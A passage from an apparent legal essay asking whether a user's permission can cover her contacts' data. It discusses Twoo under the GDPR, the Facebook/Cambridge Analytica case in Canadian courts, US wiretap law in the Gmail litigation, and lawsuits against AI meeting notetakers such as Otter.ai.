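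People disagree about how much would change. The EDPB, the joint board of European regulators, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, thought a special provision unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interests for AI in suitable cases. Rudl writes that the legal basis for AI training would still be Article 6 of the GDPR, with a right to object. The campaign group noyb is far more alarmed, and says in *AI* (2026) that the Council's text would make companies' interests prevail almost automatically, including over people who have never been customers of an AI company.

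Twoo passed the first step without the new article and failed the other two. If the article only makes the first step easier, an AI company that kept non-users' contacts for months would still fail for the same reasons. If noyb is right that the article would in practice settle the balance in advance, the company might succeed. Even then, it would be relying on a legal basis that doesn't require the contacts' consent, and the user still couldn't consent for them.

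### Why members are exempt and the platform is not

The Twoo members who uploaded their address books did not face fines. They could invoke the GDPR's household exemption for purely personal activities. Recital 18, an introductory passage in the GDPR, gives correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking as possible examples. The Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly in two cases, both decided under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced.

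Bodil Lindqvist, a catechist in a Swedish parish, made web pages about herself and 18 colleagues without asking them. She gave some of their telephone numbers and mentioned that one woman had injured her foot and was working half-time. In *Lindqvist* (2003) the Court held that the exemption covers only activities in the course of private or family life, and that this clearly excludes publishing information on the internet where an indefinite number of people can see it.

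In the second case, František Ryneš had fixed a camera under the eaves of his house after attackers repeatedly broke his windows. The camera also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, and its recordings led to two suspects. In *Ryneš* (2014) the Court held that his filming was not "purely" personal because the camera pointed outwards from his private space. The filming could still be lawful, since his interest in protecting his family and property could justify it. The Court also remarked that writing letters and keeping an address book are household activities even when they concern other people's private lives.

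Uploading an address book lies somewhere between keeping one and publishing it. It sends other people's details out of the home, as Ryneš's camera brought them in, but to one company rather than the whole internet. The Belgian authority accepted that members could invoke the household exemption, and recital 18 gives that view some support. Neither of the Court's judgments deals with the point directly, and a strict reader of "purely" might doubt that supplying a business with several hundred potential customers is a household matter.

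Twoo could not use the exemption for personal or household activities, and it did not try to. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that "provide the means" for such activities. According to the EDPB's *Summary Final Decision Art 60*, Twoo controlled both the purposes and the means of storing the contacts and sending invitations on its own behalf. The exemption spares someone like Ana from having to justify her address book to a regulator, but it does not cover a company that collects address books from millions of people as part of its business, even if each of them is acting privately.

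### The mother in Bad Hersfeld

A German court had earlier put the blame on the user. In May 2017 the local court in Bad Hersfeld, Hesse, heard a family case about an eleven-year-old boy whose parents had separated. The boy used WhatsApp on his smartphone, and the judge ordered his mother to get written consent from everyone in his address book for their details to be sent to WhatsApp.

The judge reasoned that WhatsApp continually sends its operator the names and numbers in a user's phone. He held that anyone who lets this happen without first asking the contacts wrongs them by infringing their right to decide about their own data. The contacts could then send that user a formal warning and charge him for the lawyer. The boy was running this risk without understanding it, so his mother had to protect him from it. The court relied on the general law of civil wrongs, so the household exemption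 doesn't defeat its argument. The exemption removes private activity from data protection legislation but does not by itself cancel every other claim one person may have against another.

The ruling has little authority. The court was a local one, at the lowest level of the German system, its decision bound only the parties, and it addressed privacy while deciding a case about a child's welfare. German critics thought the threat of costly warnings far-fetched, and pointed out that most of the boy's contacts probably used WhatsApp themselves and had accepted how it worked. That is a good point, but it leaves out the contacts who had stayed off WhatsApp, perhaps because of how it worked. Critics also found it hard to believe that tens of millions of Germans were committing a civil wrong every day. I doubt it too. It seems more likely that an ordinary user breaches no duty by having a popular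 messenger on her phone.

The Bad Hersfeld court and the Belgian authority agree that a user's permission is not her contacts' consent. The German court held the user liable for the missing consent, while the Belgian authority then asked whether the company had another legal basis. The Belgian approach is better because the company designs the upload. Twoo could have deleted the non-members' details straight after comparing them, whereas the mother in Bad Hersfeld could only write to everyone her son knew or take the messenger app away from him.

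### Who is the controller of Ana's contact list?

Suppose Ana has 400 contacts, and her agent uploads all of them to the invitation service to invite 40 guests. The service is in much the same position as Twoo. It stores the details on its own servers and decides how long to keep them, so it is a controller for that storage. Because Ana is giving a party for her mother, she can probably rely on the household exemption, at least as the Belgian authority interprets it.

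It is harder to say whether the agent's provider is a controller. Several parties can be controllers jointly, and the Court of Justice interprets the term broadly. If Ana chose the invitation service and the forty guests herself, the provider looks more like a processor that carries out her instructions. But if she said only "organise my mother's seventieth", the agent chose the service and decided to send it the whole address book. The Belgian authority treated Twoo's ticks, which had a similar effect, as an additional reason to regard Twoo as a controller, because members did not control who would receive the invitations. On that reasoning, a provider whose software decides whose details to send may be a controller too, perhaps jointly with the service.

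The provider could reply that Twoo wanted new members for itself, whereas the agent was only working out what Ana would want. This is somewhat persuasive about the purpose, since the party was Ana's idea, but less so about the means, because the provider built and runs the software that chose them. The Belgian authority's decision concerned boxes that Twoo had ticked in the same way for everyone, so it doesn't settle how to treat software that makes a new choice for each user. Even if the provider were a processor, it would still be subject to the GDPR, since recital 18 mentions processors too.

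A birthday invitation also differs from an invitation to join Twoo because its purpose is to bring Ana's relatives together, and they would expect her to have their addresses and use them for this. The service therefore has a much better argument than Twoo had that it may handle the forty guests' details on the basis of legitimate interests, provided it doesn't then recruit them as customers. It has no such argument for the other 360 people, because their details aren't needed for the party and the agent could have left them out.

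## Letting an app see friends' data: Facebook in the Canadian courts

Twoo collected mainly names, telephone numbers and email addresses. For several years, Facebook let its users give apps much more about their friends, including their profile information and the music they liked. Unlike Twoo, Facebook could argue that the friends may have consented in advance, because they had their own accounts and had accepted terms that mentioned this kind of sharing. The argument has been before the Canadian courts since 2020.

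### How a personality quiz reached people who never took it

In 2007 Facebook opened its site to games, quizzes and other apps from outside developers. There were 41 million of them by 2013, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada v. Facebook, Inc* (2024). Apps received users' data through an interface called Graph API. When a user installed an app, a screen listed the categories of information the app requested, linked to its privacy policy, and let her agree or refuse. Under the first version of Graph API, those categories could include information about her friends. If she agreed, Facebook gave the app their information along with hers, but it did not show the friends a similar screen.

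Aleksandr Kogan, then a professor at Cambridge, launched a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife" in November 2013. It gave him access to the Facebook profiles of everyone who installed it and of all their Facebook friends. In December 2015 the press reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, had bought the data and used it to build "psychographic" models for targeting political messages before the 2016 American presidential election.

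Facebook's rules for developers prohibited this. An app could request only the data it needed, could use friends' data only to improve the app for the person who had installed it, and could not sell any of it. Both sides in the Canadian case agree that Kogan broke these rules. But Facebook never read the apps' privacy policies and checked only that the link to each policy led to a working page.

In April 2014 Facebook introduced a second version of Graph API, which stopped apps from asking for friends' information, with some exceptions that Facebook had removed by March 2018. Existing apps had a year to adapt. When Kogan applied for more data after the announcement, Facebook refused because the data would not improve the quiz for the people taking it, but it let the quiz keep collecting friends' data during the one-year transition. Facebook removed the quiz in 2015 but did not notify the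 people whose data Kogan had taken.

About 272 people in Canada installed the quiz. Facebook estimates that it may have disclosed the data of more than 600,000 Canadians, according to CIPPIC (2026), an internet law clinic that intervened in the case. Most of them were probably exposed by a friend who installed the quiz in another country. Barrie 360, a local news site, reports the Canadian privacy commissioners' finding that about 300,000 installers worldwide exposed 87 million other people, or 290 each. If the 272 Canadian installers were typical, they exposed fewer than 80,000 people between them.

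### The Commissioner's findings and the first two judgments

The Canadian law at issue, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), applies to businesses. It requires an individual's knowledge and consent for the collection, use or disclosure of her personal information, "except where inappropriate". Consent is therefore more central to PIPEDA than to the GDPR. Consent must also be meaningful, which means the company must state its purposes so that the individual can reasonably understand how it will use or disclose the information. An authorised representative, such as a guardian or someone with a power of attorney, can consent for another person, but installing a quiz app does not make a user her friends' representative.

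The Privacy Commissioner, who oversees the Act, investigated after a complaint in 2018. The report, dated 25 April 2019 (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2020), concluded that Facebook had not obtained meaningful consent from users or their friends and had not protected their information adequately. In February 2020 the Commissioner asked the Federal Court to declare that Facebook had broken the law.

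In *Privacy Commissioner of Canada v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), Justice Manson of the Federal Court dismissed the Commissioner's application. He found himself in an "evidentiary vacuum" because the Commissioner had called no users to say what they understood or expected, and no experts to say what Facebook could have done differently. Without such evidence, he thought he could only speculate about what users would read and understand. He also held that Facebook's duty to protect the information ended once it passed the information to an app.

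The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed this decision on 9 September 2024. Under PIPEDA, a judge must decide what a reasonable person would have understood, and no number of individual witnesses could settle that question. There was also plenty of evidence on it, including the policies themselves and Facebook's practices. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told the US Senate that he imagined most people did not read the policies in full. Among app developers, 46% had not reviewed Facebook's rules since launching their apps.

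The appeal court's view of the evidence is especially persuasive about the friends. Facebook never showed them the permission screen, so no survey is needed to establish that they learned nothing from it, though a survey might help show how well installers understood it.

### Why the friends' consent was a separate matter

The Federal Court had not asked separately whether the friends consented. The Federal Court of Appeal called this an overarching error, because PIPEDA requires a court to ask "whether each user who had their data disclosed consented to that disclosure". Even if the court had found that the people who installed the app consented, that would not have settled the case against Facebook over their friends, who were nearly everyone whose data it disclosed.

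The two groups also received different information. Installers could see what data a particular app requested, open its privacy policy and refuse. Friends couldn't do any of this for individual apps and didn't know which ones were requesting their data. The court held that the only possible conclusion on the evidence was that Facebook had failed to obtain the friends' meaningful consent.

The court reached the same conclusion about the installers. A reasonable person who took a personality quiz would not have understood that she was accepting a risk that its developer would take her data and her friends' data and sell them for political advertising. Since the installers had not properly consented for themselves, it is even harder to derive their friends' consent from theirs. But the friends' lack of consent doesn't depend on this. Even if Kogan had explained the whole scheme to every installer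 and each had agreed, their friends would have known no more than before.

The court says that organisations "can rely on third-party consent to disclose data" if they take reasonable measures to ensure that it is meaningful. The third party here is the app, not a user consenting for friends. Facebook could have let the developer ask for consent, but the developer still had to ask the people whose data it wanted.

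### What the friends had accepted when they joined

According to the judgment, Facebook argued mainly that all its users had agreed for themselves, not that a user who installed an app could agree on behalf of her friends, as Twoo had argued about its members. To join, users had to accept Terms of Service of about 4,500 words, and Facebook then treated them as having also read a Data Policy of about 9,100 words. The Data Policy said that anyone who could see what a user shared could share it with others, including the apps they used. An app could ask a user's friend for permission to see things the user had shared only with friends.

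If this worked, the friends would have authorised the installer, as Ana's aunt authorises Ana when she asks Ana to tell whoever is cooking what she can't eat. The aunt can agree to this without knowing the caterer's name. Why couldn't a Facebook user agree to let her friends show her profile to the apps they used?

The Federal Court of Appeal answered that the wording was too broad for readers to understand what they were agreeing to. New members were accepting "an unknown disclosure, to an unknown app, at an unknown time in the future", for a purpose they also didn't know. A Facebook user reading the Data Policy in 2013 knew less about what an app would do with her profile than the aunt knows about her dietary needs, which she expects somebody to use to feed her even though she doesn't know the caterer.

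Facebook's policy gave the example of a friend who shares her list of friends with a music app to see what they are listening to. Facebook also promised that an app that got someone's information through a friend could use it only in connection with that friend. As the court noted, nothing in this passage would lead a reader to expect an app to sell profiles for political advertising. So even if the friends had agreed to something by joining Facebook, they had not agreed to what Kogan did.

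The judgment concerns more than Kogan's dishonesty. The developer of an honest music app would have kept Facebook's promise about friends' data, but the friends still wouldn't have known that the app existed or what it was for, so the court's reasoning about unknown apps seems to apply there too. PIPEDA's rule on implied consent might help the developer, since it allows such consent for less sensitive information and takes account of people's reasonable expectations. Someone who shares her taste in music with friends might well expect one of them to use it in a music app, but she would hardly expect the developer to keep a record of it after her friend had deleted the app.

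Facebook could also point to its settings. A page called "Information Accessible Through Your Friends" let users restrict what their friends' apps could see, and users could block all apps from their non-public information. These settings protected users who found them, but the court replied that many of Facebook's settings allowed disclosure unless the user changed them, and that consent requires "active, affirmative choice, not choice by default".

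This goes too far as a general statement about PIPEDA. The Act's examples include a form with a box for people who don't want their name and address passed to other organisations, and the Act presumes that those who leave the box empty have consented. But people filling in the form can see the box and read what will happen if they leave it empty. Most of Facebook's users would have had to look for a settings page about apps they had not installed. The court's conclusion about the friends doesn't depend on the broader statement.

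Justice Rennie, who wrote the judgment, conceded that the result might have been different if contractual consent were enough. A company's terms will almost always contain a clause that appears to permit what the company did. PIPEDA also requires the consent to be meaningful, and to decide whether it was, he would consider the length and clarity of the terms, the sensitivity of the information, the default settings and whether users could negotiate.

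These factors bear on the clause in Meta's privacy policy about messages that "you or others" exchange with its AI features. Suppose Ana uses Muse and her aunt uses Facebook. The aunt has accepted Meta's terms, so Meta might argue that she agreed to let Ana's agent read what she writes. Under the appeal court's reasoning, that argument would fail unless the terms enabled her to understand what the agent would do with her messages. If Ana's agent comes from a company whose products the aunt has never used, the company can't make this argument.

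### Responsibility, and the appeal to the Supreme Court

Facebook argued that it could not have read the privacy policies of millions of apps and was entitled to trust developers to keep their contracts. The Federal Court of Appeal accepted that reading them all might have been impossible, but said that Facebook had created the problem by inviting the apps onto its site, and had profited from them. Facebook didn't read the policies and the friends couldn't, so it had left the supervision of apps to the small number of users who installed them, who may not have read the policies either. The court held that Facebook had failed to protect the data and could not escape its statutory duties by contract. The US Federal Trade Commission had already imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook, and Britain's ICO had fined it £500,000. Facebook settled with both without admitting wrongdoing.

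A better argument for Facebook concerns the Commissioner's own conduct. After an investigation in 2008 and 2009, the Commissioner recommended that Facebook stop disclosing the data of people who had not added an app themselves, but then dropped the recommendation because Facebook was planning permission screens and many apps were social by nature. In September 2010 the Commissioner told Facebook that it had met its commitments. Facebook could reasonably feel aggrieved when the same office later took it to court over friends' data, and Justice Rennie acknowledged that the Commissioner's language had been "broad and unqualified".

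He still rejected the argument, because the Commissioner had also urged Facebook to keep improving its oversight of developers, and an old letter could not prevent a regulator from doing its statutory duty. The history might be a reason for leniency towards Facebook, but it is not evidence that the friends consented, because neither a regulator's approval nor an installer's counts as their consent.

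Facebook appealed, and a lawyer for the company told the Supreme Court that the appeal court's decision was flawed (Swift, *Facebook prods Canada's Supreme Court to consider Cambridge Analytica case*, 2025). In December 2025, the Commissioner defended the decision, arguing that the appeal court had been right to interpret PIPEDA "dynamically" as technology changes (MLex, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada weighs in with Supreme Court over Facebook breach*, 2025). In the lower courts, Facebook had argued that the Act balances privacy against commercial interests, that its policies and settings had explained the sharing to everyone, and that the Commissioner had not proved otherwise. The Commissioner had replied that the length of the policies and the lack of any notice to friends were proof enough.

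CIPPIC supported a strong reading of the Act, under which individuals have a right to privacy and companies have only a need for information. It reports that members of the court seemed receptive, though as an intervener it may not be the best judge of how its own argument went. *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against Facebook reach nation's top court* (Swift, 2026) describes Facebook's lawyer as often on the defensive during about three hours of argument, but judges' questions are a poor guide to their votes.

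The Supreme Court of Canada heard *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* on 19 March 2026 and reserved judgment. The docket lists no decision in its entries up to 3 July. On 26 October the Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026) referred to the case as though it were still open, and the law firm Fasken (2026) included no ruling in its Canadian news for November. The 2024 judgment is therefore the latest decision on the merits, but the appeal court has suspended its order and the Supreme Court could overturn it. If the Supreme Court does so because the Commissioner brought too little evidence, it may not decide whether general terms can ever provide the friends' consent.

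### Whether users look after their friends' data

Ana's permission isn't her aunt's consent, but it gives her aunt some protection if Ana, who knows her and cares about her, would refuse to hand over anything her aunt would mind sharing. Someone might therefore think it reasonable to leave the decision to the user. However, there is some evidence that people don't protect their friends this way very reliably.

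Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, studied 3,108 students in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that offered undergraduates $100 each in bitcoin. When the students signed up, the researchers asked them for the email addresses of five friends. They also told a randomly chosen half that they would get a pizza to share with these friends. Students could shield their friends by entering invalid addresses, so the researchers used these entries to measure protection.

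The students who were offered pizza were less likely to give only invalid addresses. Those who had said they cared about privacy responded much as the others did. Because the researchers assigned the offer at random, the pizza very likely caused the difference, which is an advantage over surveys that ask people how much they value their friends' privacy.

It is less clear that the students betrayed their friends. An email address at one's own university is not very private, and the friends stood to get some pizza. Students who gave invalid addresses might have been careless rather than loyal, and the prospect of eating with five friends is a good reason to type their addresses correctly. The students may also have trusted a project run by their own university more than they would have trusted an unknown quiz. The experiment shows that a small reward can change what people disclose about others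 when the information is fairly harmless. It doesn't show how many students would have disclosed a friend's medical history for the same reward.

Pu and Grossklags (2015) came closer to the Facebook case in *Using Conjoint Analysis to Investigate the Value of Interdependent Privacy in Social App Adoption Scenarios*. Interdependent privacy means that one person's privacy depends on what others choose to share. In a conjoint analysis, participants choose between products that differ in several respects, and researchers infer from their choices how much they value each feature. Here the products were imaginary social apps that differed in price and in how much data they collected about the user and her friends. If someone will pay a dollar more for an app that doesn't collect her friends' profiles, keeping those profiles private is worth about a dollar to her.

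The participants put some value on their friends' data, but less than on their own. Most people have many friends, so the value per friend must have been very small. But nobody in the study had to pay for a real app or face a friend afterwards. Participants may also have set a low value because they thought their friends wouldn't mind, rather than because they didn't care about their friends.

Neither study measures what people do when they connect an AI agent to their email, but together they give a reason to doubt that users' permission protects other people well. The user gets the pizza, the quiz result or the organised party, while any harm falls mainly on someone else. Guardians may also be tempted to benefit at someone else's expense, but they have legal duties to the people they represent. An app's permission screen imposes no such duties on the user.

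### Privacy dependencies

Even a conscientious user could not protect her friends completely. In *Privacy Dependencies* (2020), Barocas and Levy survey the ways one person's privacy depends on what other people do. They trace this dependence to our ties to other people, our similarities to them and our differences from them.

An observer learned about the Facebook friends because someone they knew agreed to share what she could see. Ana's address book and messages expose her aunt in the same way. Consent fails here because the company asks the wrong person, though in principle it could ask the right one. A developer could have written to each friend before collecting her profile, but contacting 87 million friends would have made the quiz impractical.

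Inferences from similarity are harder to deal with. Suppose a company has the quiz answers of many people who gave proper consent, together with the music and pages they like. It may find that people with certain tastes tend to be anxious, and then guess that somebody else with those tastes is anxious too, although she has never taken a quiz and none of her friends has mentioned her. The quiz takers disclosed only facts about themselves, so they didn't need her permission. She could refuse to share her tastes if the company asks, but she has no say over what it has learned from other people, and she may not know that liking a certain band reveals anything.

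People can also be exposed by how they differ from others. If an insurer offers a discount to drivers who let it track them, and most careful drivers accept, it may assume that those who refuse are careless. Each driver who accepts has every right to make that decision about her own data, but together they make it costly for the others to keep theirs private.

Barocas and Levy's distinctions show two weaknesses in individual consent. When information about a person is passed on by someone she knows, she has had no say, and her own consent would be a remedy. When a company infers something about her from strangers' data, there may be nobody whose consent would help, so any protection has to come from limits on what the company may infer or do. The chain of authority is relevant mainly to the first situation, in which Ana can't waive her aunt's claim over the messages. In the second, no one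 purports to waive anything for the aunt.

Facebook eventually dealt with apps' access to data about users' friends without getting anyone's consent. The second version of its Graph API stopped apps from asking for most of that data, and people who installed an app could still play a game or take a quiz. The same solution is harder to apply to an agent that reads Ana's email, because her aunt's messages are part of what Ana wants it to read. The provider can still limit what the agent keeps and where it sends it.

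## Messages and meetings: when one participant's consent is enough

In the Facebook case, the Canadian appeal court asked whether each user had agreed to the disclosure of her own data. For recording a conversation, American federal law requires only one participant's consent. If Ana and her uncle talk on the telephone, she can record the call, or let somebody else record it, without telling him. This is the clearest area in which one person's permission is enough for everyone involved, so it looks like a counterexample to the argument that Ana cannot waive other people's claims.

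### What one participant can permit

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to intercept a telephone call, a private conversation or an electronic message. It also lets the people affected sue. The main exception, which lawyers call one-party consent, is in paragraph (2)(d) of the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). It allows a private person to intercept a communication if they are a party to it or if "one of the parties to the communication has given prior consent".

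The exception makes the recording lawful because Ana agreed, whatever the uncle thinks about it. It doesn't treat him as having consented. Federal wiretap law gives him no claim against a recording that Ana makes or allows, so she has no claim to waive on his behalf.

One participant's consent isn't enough, however, if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue). Someone who records a call to blackmail the other person can't defend himself by saying he took part in the call.

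A second statute, the Stored Communications Act, covers messages that a company stores. It generally bars companies that provide email or storage to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. Section 2702(b)(3), as printed in the U.S. Code (2010), allows disclosure with the consent of the sender "or an addressee or intended recipient", so either Ana or her aunt can let Ana's email provider disclose a message between them. The provider may still refuse, because the section permits disclosure without requiring it. Ana needs no exception to forward the message herself, because the section restricts only providers.

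An agent that goes through ten years of old mail mostly raises questions under this second statute, because courts generally apply the Wiretap Act only to messages captured in transit. The Wiretap Act does cover an agent that listens to a call or meeting.

Federal law sets a minimum that no state may relax, but some states require the consent of everyone in the conversation, according to the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. California is one of them. Section 631 of its penal code covers anyone who reads a message in transit, or tries to learn what it means, without the consent of all parties. Section 632 covers anyone, including a participant, who records a "confidential communication" without that consent. A victim can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times her actual loss, whichever is greater. In California, Ana would therefore need her uncle's consent to record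 a confidential call with him. If the other person were a small child, a parent might be able to give proxy consent.

### The risk of the listener

The usual defence of one-party consent is that anyone who speaks to another person takes the risk of what she will do with his words. The US Supreme Court relied on this idea in *United States v. White* (1971), where police officers listened through a radio transmitter worn by an informer. Four of the justices reasoned that a man who confides in a companion already risks being reported, and that the Constitution gives him no more protection when the companion wears a transmitter. The case concerned police searches, but the reasoning applies at least as well to private life. The uncle knows that Ana may remember what he says and repeat it to her mother, and a recording lets her repeat it more accurately.

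This defence also accounts for Ana's own interest in the conversation, which is part of her life as much as his. A rule requiring everyone's consent would sometimes protect the wrong person. A tenant whose landlord threatens her by phone has good reason to record him, and he would refuse if she asked.

The objection is that a human listener differs from a machine. Justice Harlan, dissenting in *White*, thought people would lose much of their spontaneity if they had to expect that any companion might be transmitting their words to someone else. California's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), where one party to a private call had let someone listen on an extension. The court accepted that a person who confides in someone risks betrayal, but thought this quite different from having an unannounced second listener, whether a person or a device, on the line at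 the same moment.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the machine does. If Ana's recorder only stores her uncle's exact words, he loses the benefit of her forgetting, which is a real loss but close to the risk he took by talking to her. He loses more if software can search the recording along with everything else he has ever said to her and summarise his health or opinions. If a company keeps the recording for its own purposes, it is hard to believe that he accepted the risk. He chose to talk to Ana and judged her discretion from years of knowing her, but he made no judgement about the company and may not know it was there.

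One could reply that he also took a risk on Ana's judgement about tools, just as everyone who writes to her accepts that she keeps her mail with some provider. That is fair for uses he could expect, such as storing and delivering the mail. American courts began to consider how much further this acceptance extends in litigation over Gmail.

### The Gmail litigation

Google used to scan the text of messages sent to and from Gmail accounts to choose advertisements for the account holders. Gmail users sued, as did people who had only exchanged messages with them. In asking the court to dismiss the case, Google (2013) argued that people who send email can't be surprised if the recipient's provider processes it, just as someone who writes a letter to a business colleague can't be surprised if the colleague's assistant opens it.

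If senders had impliedly consented by writing to a Gmail address, that alone would have met the federal requirement of one party's consent. If users had consented too, Google would also have satisfied California's all-party rule.

Judge Lucy Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Google's consent defense in *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* on 26 September 2013. She held that, on the facts alleged, neither Gmail users nor the people who emailed them had consented to Google's reading their mail to build profiles or choose advertisements. Gmail's terms did not make that use clear enough to its own users. She also thought that if emailing a Gmail user counted as agreeing to interception for any purpose, the prohibition on interception would mean very little.

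The comparison with the assistant has some merit, because people do expect recipients to have help with their mail. But an assistant opens letters for the colleague, while Google was also reading emails to sell advertising. A sender who expects the recipient to have help can still be surprised by that use.

Google also relied on an exclusion for equipment that a provider uses "in the ordinary course of its business". Balasubramani (2013), in *Wiretap Claims Against Gmail Scanning Survive Motion to Dismiss*, notes that Koh refused to apply it. She read it as covering only interception that helps to deliver the mail or is incidental to delivering it, which ruled out scanning for advertisements. If the exclusion covered everything a company regularly does to make money, providers could exempt themselves from the Act by changing their business.

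Koh ruled for Google on one point, dismissing the claim under section 632 because people who send email know that the recipient gets a written copy and can easily forward it. She accepted that senders take the risk of what the recipient does with an email, but she didn't think they also take the risk of what the recipient's provider does with it.

A later case against Yahoo tested what happens when a provider's terms are clear. Inside Privacy's *Court Grants in Part and Denies in Part Yahoo's Motion to Dismiss* (2014) describes the suit, which people without Yahoo accounts brought because Yahoo scanned, analysed and stored the emails they exchanged with its users. Yahoo's terms told users about this and made them responsible for telling the people they wrote to. In August 2014, Judge Koh dismissed the federal wiretap claim because Yahoo's users had consented, and federal law required only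 one participant's consent. The people suing had not consented, and their section 631 claim continued because California law required their consent too, so the same scanning could still be unlawful there.

In the Gmail case, the plaintiffs next asked to sue as a class on behalf of everyone affected. Koh refused in March 2014. Whether someone had impliedly consented depended on what that person knew, and people might have learned about the scanning from Google's own pages, the news or elsewhere. She thought the court would have to examine these differences person by person. This result is awkward because respecting the principle that consent is individual made the consent requirement harder to enforce, since a person with a small loss will rarely sue a large company alone.

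Daniel Matera, who had no Gmail account, brought a new case against Google in 2015 on behalf of people in his position. In *Matera v. Google Inc* (2016), Koh again refused to dismiss the claims on their merits. The parties then settled, but she rejected their first agreement in March 2017, partly because the proposed notice did not clearly explain what Google had been doing. That June, Google announced that it would stop using the content of Gmail messages to personalise advertisements. In 2018 the court approved a second settlement, which committed Google to this but gave the class no damages. As with the Facebook interface, a product change gave outsiders some protection without anyone asking for their consent, and no court finally decided whether the scanning had been illegal.

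A similar dispute has begun over AI. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes *Thele v. Google*, in which the plaintiffs allege that Google gave its Gemini model access to private communications by turning on Gemini features by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. The court dismissed the complaint in July 2026, and the plaintiffs have since amended it. The court found that they had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually read or explained how they had suffered concrete harm. It also held that they could not seek an injunction, because they could turn the features off. That reasoning would not apply to someone who has only written to a Gmail user, because she has no access to the user's settings.

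### A notetaker in the meeting

Otter.ai sells software that one participant, the account holder, brings into a video meeting on Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams. It transcribes what people say and sends it to Otter's servers. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, attended a Zoom meeting in February 2025 where someone else was using the software, and he sued the company that August. His complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025), makes the following allegations, none of which has yet gone to trial.

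If the meeting's host has no Otter account, Otter's notetaker asks only the host for permission to join and record, and only the host can turn it off during the meeting. If the host has an Otter account and has linked it to the meeting software, the notetaker may join without asking anyone. Otter can email participants about the recording beforehand, but the account holder has to switch this on. A competitor, Read.ai, lets any participant stop its recording.

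Otter then trains its speech recognition on the recordings. In its privacy policy, as quoted in the complaint, Otter describes the audio as "de-identified" but concedes that transcripts used for training may contain personal information. It also tells account holders to "please make sure" they have the necessary permission from "co-workers, friends or other third parties". Brewer argues that the company is shifting its legal duty onto its customers. Mondaq's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* adds that the plaintiffs consider the instruction inadequate because few participants see the document containing it.

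The instruction closely resembles Yahoo's clause and Meta's device terms, and like them it doesn't show that anybody asked for consent. Asking would have been easier here than in the Facebook case, because the participants were all present with screens in front of them. Otter designed the notetaker, so it could have had the software ask everyone.

By 2026, Brewer's case had grown to seven plaintiffs from California, Illinois and Washington. Otter's main defence, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), was that it provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host. On this view, the notetaker is an invited participant, or the host's tool for recording her own meeting.

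Judge Eumi Lee rejected that defence on 13 August 2026, at least for now. According to the National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?*, she held that the plaintiffs had a case against Otter as a third-party eavesdropper under section 631 because they alleged that it kept their conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes. She was deciding only whether the case could continue if the allegations were true, although the article's title and summary suggest that she found Otter to be an eavesdropper. The same publication's *When AI Takes Notes* makes clear that the ruling does not establish any violation.

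Federal law should have been easier for Otter to satisfy, since at least one participant had agreed to the notetaker. The plaintiffs relied on the exception for tortious purposes, arguing that Otter intercepted their conversations to use them wrongfully for training. Otter replied that its purpose was commercial, but Judge Lee answered that "committing a tort and seeking a profit are not mutually exclusive".

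She is surely right about that, but without care the argument could abolish the one-party rule. If the recording itself were the tort because some participants had not agreed to it, one participant's consent would never be enough. To avoid this, Bleicher and Landis say the exception requires an "independent" crime or tort. Using people's words to train a commercial product is at least a separate act from recording them, but the plaintiffs will have to prove that it is also a tort.

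The judge accepted that the plaintiffs had alleged a real injury. Otter had cited a case about software that tracked shoppers' clicks on a pet supply website, but she thought conversations with doctors and financial professionals were very different. She let one plaintiff invoke section 632 because he described a call with a medical professional about personal medical information, but not Brewer and another plaintiff, who had only called their conversations "private" or "sensitive". A claim under Illinois's biometric data law also survived, because Otter allegedly makes voiceprints to identify speakers. The judge dismissed the claims that Otter had hacked into participants' computers, along with several narrower privacy claims, but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

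Granola, another notetaker, captures sound directly from the user's computer, so no extra participant appears in the meeting. *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in the same court in July 2026, alleges that the company advertises this as an advantage. As Bleicher and Landis summarise the complaint, Granola posts a notice in the meeting's chat or puts a watermark on the video only if the customer chooses. On some plans it also uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, and participants without accounts can't opt out. If these allegations are true, the other participants have even less chance to object than Brewer did, because they see no unfamiliar name in the list of participants that they could ask about.

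The Granola plaintiffs also invoke the exception for tortious purposes, relying partly on alleged breaches of California's recording law. This argument is weaker than the one about training, because if breaking an all-party rule were enough to trigger the exception, the federal one-party rule would no longer apply in any state with an all-party rule.

### The user's tool or a separate listener

Section 631 does not prevent a participant from recording her own conversation, so how it applies to software depends largely on whether the software counts as part of the participant. American courts have two tests for this, both developed in cases about software on websites.

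Under the extension test, a company that only records and analyses a conversation for its client is an extension of the client, like a tape recorder in her hand. The usual authority is *Graham v. Noom* (2021), in which software recorded visitors to a weight-loss company's website and the court saw no sign that the software's maker used the recordings for itself. Under the capability test, which the same district court applied in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), a company is a third party if it can use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it never does.

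| What the company does with the conversation | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| It has no way to use it for itself | User's tool | User's tool |
| It could use it for itself but doesn't | User's tool | Separate listener |
| It uses it for itself, for instance in training | Separate listener | Separate listener |

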